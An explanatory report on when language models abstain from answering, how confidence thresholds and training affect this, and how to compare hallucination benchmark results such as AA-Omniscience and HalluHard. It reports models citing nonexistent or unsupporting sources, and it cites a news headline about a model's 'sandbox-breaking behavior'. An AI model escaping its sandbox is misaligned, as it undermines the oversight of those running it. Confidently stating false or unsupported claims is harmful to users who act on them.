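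Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a confidence cutoff at matched coverage. They took each model's answers and forced guesses, then dropped those with the lowest stated confidence until as many remained as the model had answered under I-CALM. For GPT-5 mini, this rule had a J of 0.48, slightly better than the 0.44 for the model's own decisions. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the models' own decisions were better. I-CALM's reported average gain of 28.7% over the rule combines a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, by far the weakest of the three models.

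### Models that ignore a stated penalty

GPT-5 mini's results suggest that a model can fail to make full use of the information in its confidence when it decides whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) presents a larger test of this idea, called RiskEval. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty stated in the prompt. The confidence at which answering breaks even therefore ranges from 9% to 99%. A model that followed the rule would answer nearly every question at the lowest penalty and very few at the highest.

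Wang and colleagues tested ten models, most of them small or mid-sized systems from 2025, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Abstention rates barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. The models' stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, since a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right.

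They then replaced each model's decisions with a simple rule that counts an answer only if the model's stated confidence reaches the break-even point. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's normalised utility from −0.537 to −0.087. Normalised utility is the average number of points per question divided by one plus the penalty. When the penalty is large, a wrong answer subtracts almost 1 on this scale and a correct one adds almost nothing, so the figure without its minus sign is close to the share of questions answered wrongly. GPT-5 mini answered somewhat more than half of the questions wrongly, and the rule would have cut that to about one in ten.

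This gain alone does not show that GPT-5 mini's confidence was informative. At such penalties almost any rule that abstains more will score better, and refusing every question scores zero, which was better than the rule's score for all ten models. The accuracy-rejection curves are better evidence, and their results are mixed. On Humanity's Last Exam, the area under the curve for GPT-4.1 mini was 0.049. This is below the accuracy of at least 7% implied by its calibration figures, so dropping its least confident answers did not help. For Gemini 3 Flash the area was 0.533 and the accuracy was probably about 39%, so its more confident answers were more often right.

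GPQA Diamond is a fairer test of the rule because the models answered more of its questions correctly. Averaged over all penalties, the rule raised GPT-5 mini's normalised utility from 0.252 to 0.320, compared with zero for refusing every question. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was also much smaller, at 9 percentage points compared with 58 on Humanity's Last Exam.

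The RiskEval prompt may have discouraged abstention by asking the model to "provide your best answer". Wang and colleagues also tried a version that told the model to abstain if it was not confident enough, but the abstention rates barely changed. The samples were small, with 128 questions per penalty from Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, but a model that followed the rule would have produced a difference easily large enough to detect.

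### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

A Google DeepMind study seems to point the other way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test. They recorded each model's confidence in its answers, then asked the same 1,000 questions again with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

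To test whether confidence causes abstention, they altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity separately over 25 questions it was confident about and 25 it was unsure about, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference while Gemma processed new questions made it behave as if it were more confident, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions when left alone, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

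This is strong evidence that something like confidence controls Gemma's decision to abstain, but much weaker evidence that the decisions are good. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, yet its precision when answering rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If we treat its first answers as forced guesses, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered about 47% of those it would have got right, for a J of only 0.1. The prompt may partly explain this result, since it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and a reminder that it was better to be safe than sorry.

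In the last part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, such as 70%, and told them to answer only if their confidence was higher. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen models all abstained more as the threshold rose, but they followed it only loosely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

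The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions even without a threshold.

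### What reconciles the two results

A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still ignore the penalty for a wrong answer. If it skips the questions on which its confidence is below a fixed level, it will abstain equally often whether the penalty is a tenth of a point or a hundred points. On this reading, the first parts of the DeepMind study show that such a level exists, and RiskEval shows that it doesn't change with the penalty.

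The studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Wang and colleagues used the confidence a model states, and acknowledge that its internal confidence may fit its decisions better. Kumaran and colleagues measured both stated confidence and the probabilities a model assigned to the options. The two were only loosely correlated, and each helped predict abstention. A decision that looks irrational given a model's stated confidence may therefore make more sense given its internal confidence.

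The thresholds in the DeepMind study, however, did change how often models abstained. One likely reason is that GPT-4o received a percentage it could compare directly with its confidence, whereas a model in RiskEval had to calculate that a penalty of 10 points means answering only above 91%. The abstention option also differed. Kumaran and colleagues made it a numbered choice, described as asking a more knowledgeable model for advice, which models may choose more readily than giving up.

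Moon's experiments show how much such wording can matter. Moon tested 12 versions of four openly available model families, with three to eight billion parameters, using a rule that stated a confidence threshold. Adding an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction in place, the threshold itself had little effect, and raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

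Some of their decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 75% should not answer it at 90%, but one of the 12 versions made reversals of this kind on up to 40% of the questions. Moon then told each model the probability that its answer was correct, so that it no longer had to estimate this itself. The models still barely responded to the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it exactly. At least in these small models, the failure lies in applying the threshold and would remain even if their confidence were perfectly accurate.

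Larger models seem to do somewhat better with an explicit threshold. Moon reports that the four leading models Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by refusing every question. It is unclear why the RiskEval models didn't change how often they abstained, even when told to use their confidence. The two studies shared no models, so the difference could come from the models or the prompts. Running one model with both prompts would help settle this. Neither study tested the models that now lead AA-Omniscience, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1.

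The wording effect is a reason for caution about AA-Omniscience results. A model's hallucination rate could be low partly because the model responds strongly to the prompt's invitation to admit ignorance. Forcing it to answer the questions it skipped in the public sample would show how large this effect is.

### Training a model to follow a confidence target

Training might make models follow a threshold if prompts alone don't. Earlier attempts to train them to do so failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO, a common training method. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, scores them and subtracts the group's average from each score. It then divides each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

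Suppose half the responses in a group are abstentions, which score 0, and half are wrong. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer scores −1, so the average is −0.5 and each abstention is 0.5 above it. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer scores −9, so the average is −4.5 and each abstention is 4.5 above it. The 90% target should therefore reinforce abstaining much more strongly. But the standard deviations are also 0.5 and 4.5, so dividing by them gives each abstention +1 in both cases and removes the effect of the target. The same happens in any group with only two different scores. Groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of the difference, but they were rare in training.

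He et al., most of them at ByteDance, left out the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few questions with high targets could dominate the training. They therefore multiplied all the scores by a factor that is smaller for high targets. They applied no scaling at first and strengthened it as training went on. Because the same factor applies to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the break-even confidence doesn't change.

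The result was a single model, built from the small Qwen3-4B-Base, that abstained more often when its prompt set a higher precision target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, average abstention across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and average precision when answering rose from about 68% to 81%. At the highest target, the model fell about nine points short.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had less success in a study from the same month, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, which trained the larger Qwen3-14B with scores that depended on a stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the model answered by only about two percentage points. The share changed by about as much for a control model trained with a penalty that ignored the threshold.

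The two results are compatible. Terven and colleagues also left out the division, but they used the fully shrunken scores from the start of training. When He and colleagues tried that variant, their model also failed to distinguish the targets. Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions, while He and colleagues trained on 30,000.

Terven and colleagues did better by training a separate component to judge whether an answer was correct and letting it decide whether to release the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's confidence released answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. But on NQ-Open, a question set they had not used to train the component, refusing every question would still have scored higher.

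He and colleagues, who included AA-Omniscience among their eight benchmarks, also found that closed-book facts were the hardest case. The table compares their models with versions trained only for accuracy. The shortfall is the average number of percentage points by which precision missed the target. For a target t, the score gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The results are averaged over targets from 0% to 90%.

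| Model | Training | Accuracy when forced to answer | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy only | 14% | 29 | −0.173 |
| Qwen3-4B | Confidence targets | 14% | 26 | −0.048 |
| Qwen3-30B | Accuracy only | 18% | 27 | −0.198 |
| Qwen3-30B | Confidence targets | 20% | 21 | −0.015 |

Training with targets eliminated most of the loss without reducing the models' knowledge, but both models still scored below zero, the score they would have got by refusing every question. He et al. suggest that errors on benchmarks of this kind more often come from missing facts, so confidence is less able to separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't. Missing facts explain the low accuracy but not the negative scores, because a model that recognised the gaps in its knowledge could have met the target by abstaining more.

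## Comparing leading models step by step

On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led AA-Omniscience by net score, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis. Both companies have since released strong models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, a faster relative of Carbon. Neither Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which covers Fable 5.2, nor Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives an AA-Omniscience result, so the 1 November standings are the best basis for comparison.

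### From headline scores to right and wrong answers

The results page lists only the top three models on each measure, so a reader often has two numbers for a model and has to work out the rest. For Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy is listed as 68% and the net score as 46. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives 22 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon has a reported net score of 54 and a hallucination rate (H) of 11%. Its accuracy is therefore (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59%. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy leaves between 4 and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions.

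| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 4 to 5 | about 22 |
| Abstained or partly correct | about 37 | about 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Correct as a share of correct and wrong | about 93% | about 76% |

These results come from rounded figures. Allowing for rounding, Carbon gave 58 or 59 correct answers per 100 questions, and Fable 5.1 gave 21 to 23 wrong ones.

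The net score and accuracy must come from the same run. The page lists Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 at the "max" effort setting, but its accuracy of 66% at the lower "xhigh" setting. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives 18 wrong answers per 100 questions, which may not be correct for either setting.

Readers can also use the net score, if a results page lists one, to catch errors in the other figures. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues' results page listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus. A model with no wrong answers has a net score equal to its accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% at launch, so its net score would have been 36, the highest on the page. But the page had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place with 33. The launch figures imply a hallucination rate of about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus, so the 0% was almost certainly an error.

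### How much a wrong answer costs

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs k points, the two models tie when

9.4 = 17.4 × k

which gives k = 0.54. Carbon scores better once a wrong answer costs more than roughly half of what a right one is worth. Rounding in the published figures could put the tie anywhere from 0.48 to 0.60.

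| Cost of a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 (net score) | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 answers about 27 more questions per 100 than Carbon, and on balance only about a third of those extra answers are right. A researcher who looks up every answer before using it loses only a little time to a wrong one, and might reasonably choose Fable 5.1. Carbon is the better choice for a pharmacist who might act on the answer.

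Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, and it lost most of the other 46 points by abstaining. When it answered, it was right about 93% of the time, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable.

The same article called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the highest net score, but Artificial Analysis lists a lower hallucination rate, 4%, for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is not among the top three by net score, so its net score is at most 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, it therefore answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Argon gave even fewer wrong answers than Carbon, but at least ten fewer right ones per 100 questions.

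### Two models with the same net score

Argon also took the original version of the test, on which it had an accuracy of 51% and a hallucination rate of 15%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a rate of 51%. Their net scores were almost identical:

- Argon failed 49 of every 100 questions and gave a wrong answer to 15% of those, or about 7. Its net score was about 44.
- Astra failed 37 and gave a wrong answer to 51% of those, or about 19. Its net score was also about 44.

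Per 100 questions, Astra gave 12 more right answers than Argon and nearly 12 more wrong ones, so their net scores are about the same when a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. A buyer who saw only those scores would have no reason to prefer either model, although Argon left about 42 questions in 100 without a right or wrong answer and Astra only about 18. Astra leads by about 54 to 47 if a wrong answer loses half a point, but Argon leads by about 29 to 6 if it loses three points.

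Some outlets report a hallucination rate of 54% for Astra, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 51% at the model's max setting. Artificial Analysis' figure is preferable because the company ran the test. The difference is small. With an accuracy of 63%, a rate of 54% would mean about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 19.

OpenAI also publishes a far lower "hallucination rate" for Astra, but it comes from a different measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that the figure in the launch post changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release, while the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. Comparing OpenAI's 2% for Astra with Artificial Analysis' 11% for Carbon would make Astra look much more cautious, even though Astra's rate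 on AA-Omniscience was several times higher than Carbon's.

### How the leaders have changed since November 2025

The highest net score rose from about 5 to 54 in a year. The table breaks the leading result at each date into right and wrong answers.

| Date | Model with the highest net score | Net score | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | 36 | 31 |
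| Later in November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53 | 40 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55 | 22 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 40 | 61 | 21 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 63 | 19 |
| 1 November 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59 | 4 to 5 |

Some of these gains came from more correct answers and some from fewer wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in 2025 by answering more questions correctly, even though it also gave more wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus. The Decoder reported an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, cut that rate by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Accuracy rose by only about two points, so nearly all of the 20-point gain in net score came from fewer wrong answers.

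Claude Fable 5 then gained another 7 points, mainly through higher accuracy, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted when the model was released. OpenAI's improvement came later, with Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%, which works out to about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions. Astra gave half as many wrong answers and four more correct ones per 100 questions.

Hallucination rates have not fallen steadily at every company. At the launch of Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported that the model's hallucination rate was 14 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, although its net score was 7 points better. xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025. By April 2026, Jackson and colleagues' results page showed the newer Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate of any model, at 17%. Later Grok models had higher rates.

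Grok 4.20's low hallucination rate seems to have come with fewer correct answers. The third-place net score in April was 20, so Grok 4.20 can't have scored higher than that. Given its 17% hallucination rate, its accuracy was at most about 32%, compared with 39% for Grok 4.

### What must stay the same

Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across versions of the benchmark. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. Argon's published rate was 15% on the original version and 4% on version 1.1. A reader who compared the old 15% with Carbon's 11% on version 1.1 would conclude that Carbon guesses less often, when Argon's rate on that version is lower.

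Removing easy questions can't explain the drop, since it leaves the hallucination rate unchanged, but the corrections may explain some of it. If 3% of the original questions were faulty, as in SimpleQA, there would be 180 faulty questions, and Argon gave only about 440 wrong answers on the whole original test. Many of those answers could have been correct responses to faulty questions. New questions or a change in the model or its settings could also have contributed.

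Claude Fable 5.1's scores also changed unexpectedly, with its net score rising from 43 to 46 and its accuracy from 67% to 68% on version 1.1, while most models scored lower. If Artificial Analysis had only dropped 3,000 questions that Fable 5.1 answered correctly, its accuracy would have fallen to about 34%, so the revision did much more than make the test harder.

Many models have an effort setting that lets the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. Claude Fable 5.1 has five levels, and Artificial Analysis found that the highest used 11 times as many output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) as the lowest across the Intelligence Index. More effort doesn't always help on questions that test memory. In September, Jackson and colleagues' page listed Astra with a net score of 44 on "high" and 43 on the more expensive "xhigh".

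Carbon's result comes from the "high" setting and Fable 5.1's from "max", and there is no reason to think the two labels mean the same amount of reasoning. A fair comparison can use either each model's best setting or settings that cost about the same per question, as long as it applies the same rule to both models.

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompt, but it changed the grader in August 2026, and Claude Fable 5's results suggest that the change had a considerable effect. In June, the model had a net score of 40, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave its hallucination rate as 55%. By September, its published accuracy was 65.4% and its hallucination rate was 63.6%.

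| Claude Fable 5, per 100 questions | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61 | 65 |
| Wrong | 21 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly correct | 17 | 13 |
| Hallucination rate | 55% | 64% |

The number of wrong answers hardly changed, but about four more responses per 100 were marked correct. The new grader may have accepted answers that the old one had marked partly correct. A second run of the test could also have produced different responses. Claude Opus 5 shows a similar increase, from the 50% that The Decoder reported at launch to about 62% on the August results page.

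Such a shift is consistent with the small effect on the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported. Under the index's weights at the time, Fable 5's four extra points of accuracy would have added about 0.3 to the index, and its higher hallucination rate would have subtracted about 0.3. The apparent increase in a Claude model's hallucination rate over the summer is therefore weak evidence that the model itself began to guess more.

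Anthropic's safety filters block some requests to Claude Fable, and another Claude model answers instead. For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

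Evaluators score these fallback answers in different ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis included them in a blended score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of results with the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The blended score measures what a customer receives, while the stricter one measures how Fable performs without the fallback.

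Counting the fallback model's answers as abstentions can change the hallucination rate far more than the net score. Suppose the fallback model supplied 5 of Fable 5.1's answers per 100 questions, 3 right and 2 wrong. Counting these as abstentions would leave 65 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 15 others. The net score would fall by only one point, from 46 to 45, but the hallucination rate would fall from 69% to 57%.

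Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. If Fable 5.2 scores differently on AA-Omniscience, part of the difference may come from how often the older Claude models answer in its place.

### How much difference chance can make

The 3,000 questions are a sample of the many that the benchmark's makers could have written. Another 3,000 of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error of a percentage p, measured on n questions, is

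1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 68% on 3,000 questions has a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points either way. The hallucination rate is based only on the questions the model didn't answer correctly, about 960 for Fable 5.1, so its rate of 69% has a larger margin of 2.9 points.

The net score needs a slightly different formula, since each question can add a point, subtract one or do neither. With c and i as the shares of correct and incorrect answers, the margin in points is

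100 × 1.96 × √((c + i − (c − i)²) / n)

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59% ± 1.8 | 68% ± 1.7 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% ± 1.7 | 69% ± 2.9 |
| Net score | 54 ± 2.1 | 46 ± 3.0 |

Carbon's hallucination rate has a small margin of error despite its smaller denominator, because percentages close to 0% or 100% vary less than those in the middle.

The margin of error for the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the net scores of Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, that is 3.7 points, so Carbon's 8-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. The 2-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 is well within the margin, so we can't tell from the published scores which of them is really ahead. Chance also affects the estimate of the penalty for a wrong answer at which Carbon overtakes Fable 5.1. The estimate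 is 0.54, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7.

These margins are accurate only if the questions are independent. Several questions may come from the same manual or statute, and a model that answers one of them correctly may well answer the others correctly too. In that case, the true margins are somewhat wider.

Jackson and colleagues used the same questions in all ten runs, so their standard deviation of less than half a point shows only how much a net score changes when the model and the grader produce new outputs, not how much it depends on which questions were sampled. A model that gave the same replies and received the same grades every time would have a standard deviation of zero, but its score could still be several points too high if the sample happened to contain many questions it could answer correctly.

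For comparison, the standard deviation from the choice of questions is about 1.1 points for Carbon's net score and 1.5 for Fable 5.1's. Artificial Analysis runs version 1.1 once per model. The formulas already account for the randomness in a single run, so variation between runs needs no separate allowance.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Because both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can be more precise than comparing their overall scores. An unusually hard set of questions would lower both scores more than it would change the difference between them.

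Suppose that Model X gets 60% of 3,000 questions right and Model Y gets 62%. The margin for the difference between two separate scores of this size is about 2.5 points, so Y's lead of 2 points could be luck. But suppose that the grades for each question look like this:

| | Y correct | Y not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **X correct** | 1,680 | 120 |
| **X not correct** | 180 | 1,020 |

McNemar's test compares two models using only the questions on which their results differed. X and Y had the same result on 2,700 questions. On the other 300, Y did better on 180 and X on 120. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of doing better on any of these 300 questions, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand attempts. Y's lead is therefore very probably real.

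The same approach works for the net score:

1. Give each response 1 for correct, −1 for incorrect and 0 for anything else.
2. Subtract one model's number from the other's on every question.
3. Average the differences to get the lead, which is in points when multiplied by 100.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of questions, then multiply by 1.96 to get the margin.

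The margin of error for the difference in hallucination rates is harder to calculate, because the two models fail different questions. One solution is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 3,000 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculates both models' rates on that draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences between the rates gives the margin. Each drawn question must keep both models' grades, or the comparison loses the benefit of testing them on the same questions.

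All of these methods require the grade for every response, which the headline figures don't include. An outside researcher can produce these grades by running both models on the public questions with the same prompt and grader. The original public sample has 600 questions, which gives each model's accuracy a margin of error of about 4 points, so the question-by-question method is especially useful for a sample of that size.

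Public and private results match closely, but a single model's scores can still differ by this much because net scores vary widely across models. If the standard deviation of net scores were 25 points, the correlation of 0.991 would leave a typical discrepancy of about 3 points for a single model.

The match also dates from the launch of version 1.1 in October 2026, before developers had time to train on the new public questions, so it is a useful baseline. If a later model scores 10 points higher on the public questions than on the private ones, its training data may have included the public ones.

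### Differences between subjects

A model that leads overall can still be weak in the subject a user cares about. At launch, models from three laboratories led the benchmark's six domains, and Jackson and colleagues advised choosing a model based on the intended use rather than general performance.

Smaller groups of questions have wider margins of error. If version 1.1 divides its questions evenly, each of the six domains has 500, and the margin for a model's accuracy in one domain is about 4 points. Each of the 42 topics would have about 71 questions and a margin of nearly 12 points, so a 5-point lead in a single topic is very weak evidence that the leading model is more accurate.

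Comparing models on many topics also produces false discoveries. If two models were equally good at everything, testing each of the 42 topics at the usual 5% error rate would still produce about two "significant" differences. A user who needs a model for tax law should choose that topic before seeing the results, instead of searching the table for topics where a favourite model wins.

The colours on the results page can exaggerate small differences. Artificial Analysis scales them separately for each domain, from green for the highest-scoring model to red for the lowest. A green cell shows that a model does well in that domain compared with other models. It doesn't show whether the model does better in law than in medicine, or how far it is ahead of the runner-up.

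Reports of domain results should give the numbers of correct, wrong and other responses for each model, along with the margin. Users can then weight the domains by how often each comes up. Suppose one model has a net score of 60 in law and 30 in software, while another has 45 and 50. The second model leads 47.5 to 45 if the domains are weighted equally, but the first leads 54 to 46 for a firm that asks four legal questions for every software question.

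## Do the rankings hold with web search, long answers and questions that have no answer?

AA-Omniscience sends a model one short question at a time through a developer interface, without web search or earlier conversation. Most people use chatbots in apps, where the model can search, writes at length and answers follow-up questions. Several other benchmarks are closer to ordinary use in some respect, and some rank the models quite differently.

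### Long answers with sources

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three-turn conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. In law, research papers and medical guidelines, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. To save money, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 of the 250 questions in each of these three fields.

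A judge built on GPT-5-mini then checks up to five claims from each response. It searches the web for the cited source and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. The paper gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper is real, but it requires answers that do not change over time. In programming, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, function or argument.

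This rate differs from AA-Omniscience's in two ways. Its denominator includes correct claims and excludes abstentions, so it is closer to the share of attempted answers that are wrong. It also counts a true statement as a hallucination if the cited source does not contain it, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the model's statements are false.

The table gives the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

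| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking had the lower average without web search, but Claude Opus 4.5 had the lower average with it. A user with search switched on who relied on the closed-book ranking would have chosen the wrong model.

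The benefit of search also varied by field. With search, the hallucination rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 Thinking in law and for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming, though both increases are small enough to be chance. The large gains were in research and medicine, where a model without search has to rely on its training for the contents of a particular paper or guideline.

### Missing sources and unsupported claims

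For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported the two kinds of failure separately. With search, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims that cited a missing source fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, a cut of more than four fifths. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, a cut of about two thirds.

These two shares overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the missing sources from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which fails to back them up:

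| Share of all claims (research) | Source missing | Source real, claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2 Thinking's improvement came from a drop in missing sources. The share of claims that misreported a real source hardly changed. Misreported sources are harder for a user to catch, since the link works and the paper is on the right subject.

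The likely reason is that a paper's existence is easier to check than its content. Its title and authors appear on many web pages, so a single search result can confirm them. The details are often only in the full text, usually a PDF, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. They think this explains much of the difference between the two models. If so, part of Claude's lead comes from choosing sources that are easier to read but less useful to someone who needs the original research.

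Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims by hand, and the judge matched their agreed verdict on 97.0% of the sources and 87.9% of the contents. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the contents. Because the judge differed from the agreed verdict on about one content in eight, a gap of two or three points between models means little.

### Longer conversations and longer answers

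When models had to cite sources, their hallucination rates rose in later turns. A model sees the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming tasks, the rates fell, probably because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

A rate per claim also doesn't account for answer length. On the legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same rate of unsupported claims at low and high reasoning effort, 46.2% and 44.8%. But the judge extracted 1,184 claims at low effort and 1,454 at high effort, so the number of unsupported claims rose from about 550 to about 650. GPT-5.2's rate did fall with reasoning, from 46.4% with none to 25.7% at high effort, though not steadily.

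AA-Omniscience avoids this problem by asking for one short answer, but that format also makes abstaining easier. The models Fan and colleagues tested abstained far more often on short factual questions than in long answers. A model with a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may therefore abstain less readily in a long reply than its score suggests.

### Search still depends on memory

The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment that suggests closed-book knowledge still matters when a model can search. Researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu tested eleven models on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require many steps of web research. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly without any tools.

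The researchers then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5's accuracy fell to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. More than half of the search queries came from the models' own reasoning rather than from anything they had found. When relevant evidence did appear, the models used it less than a third of the time.

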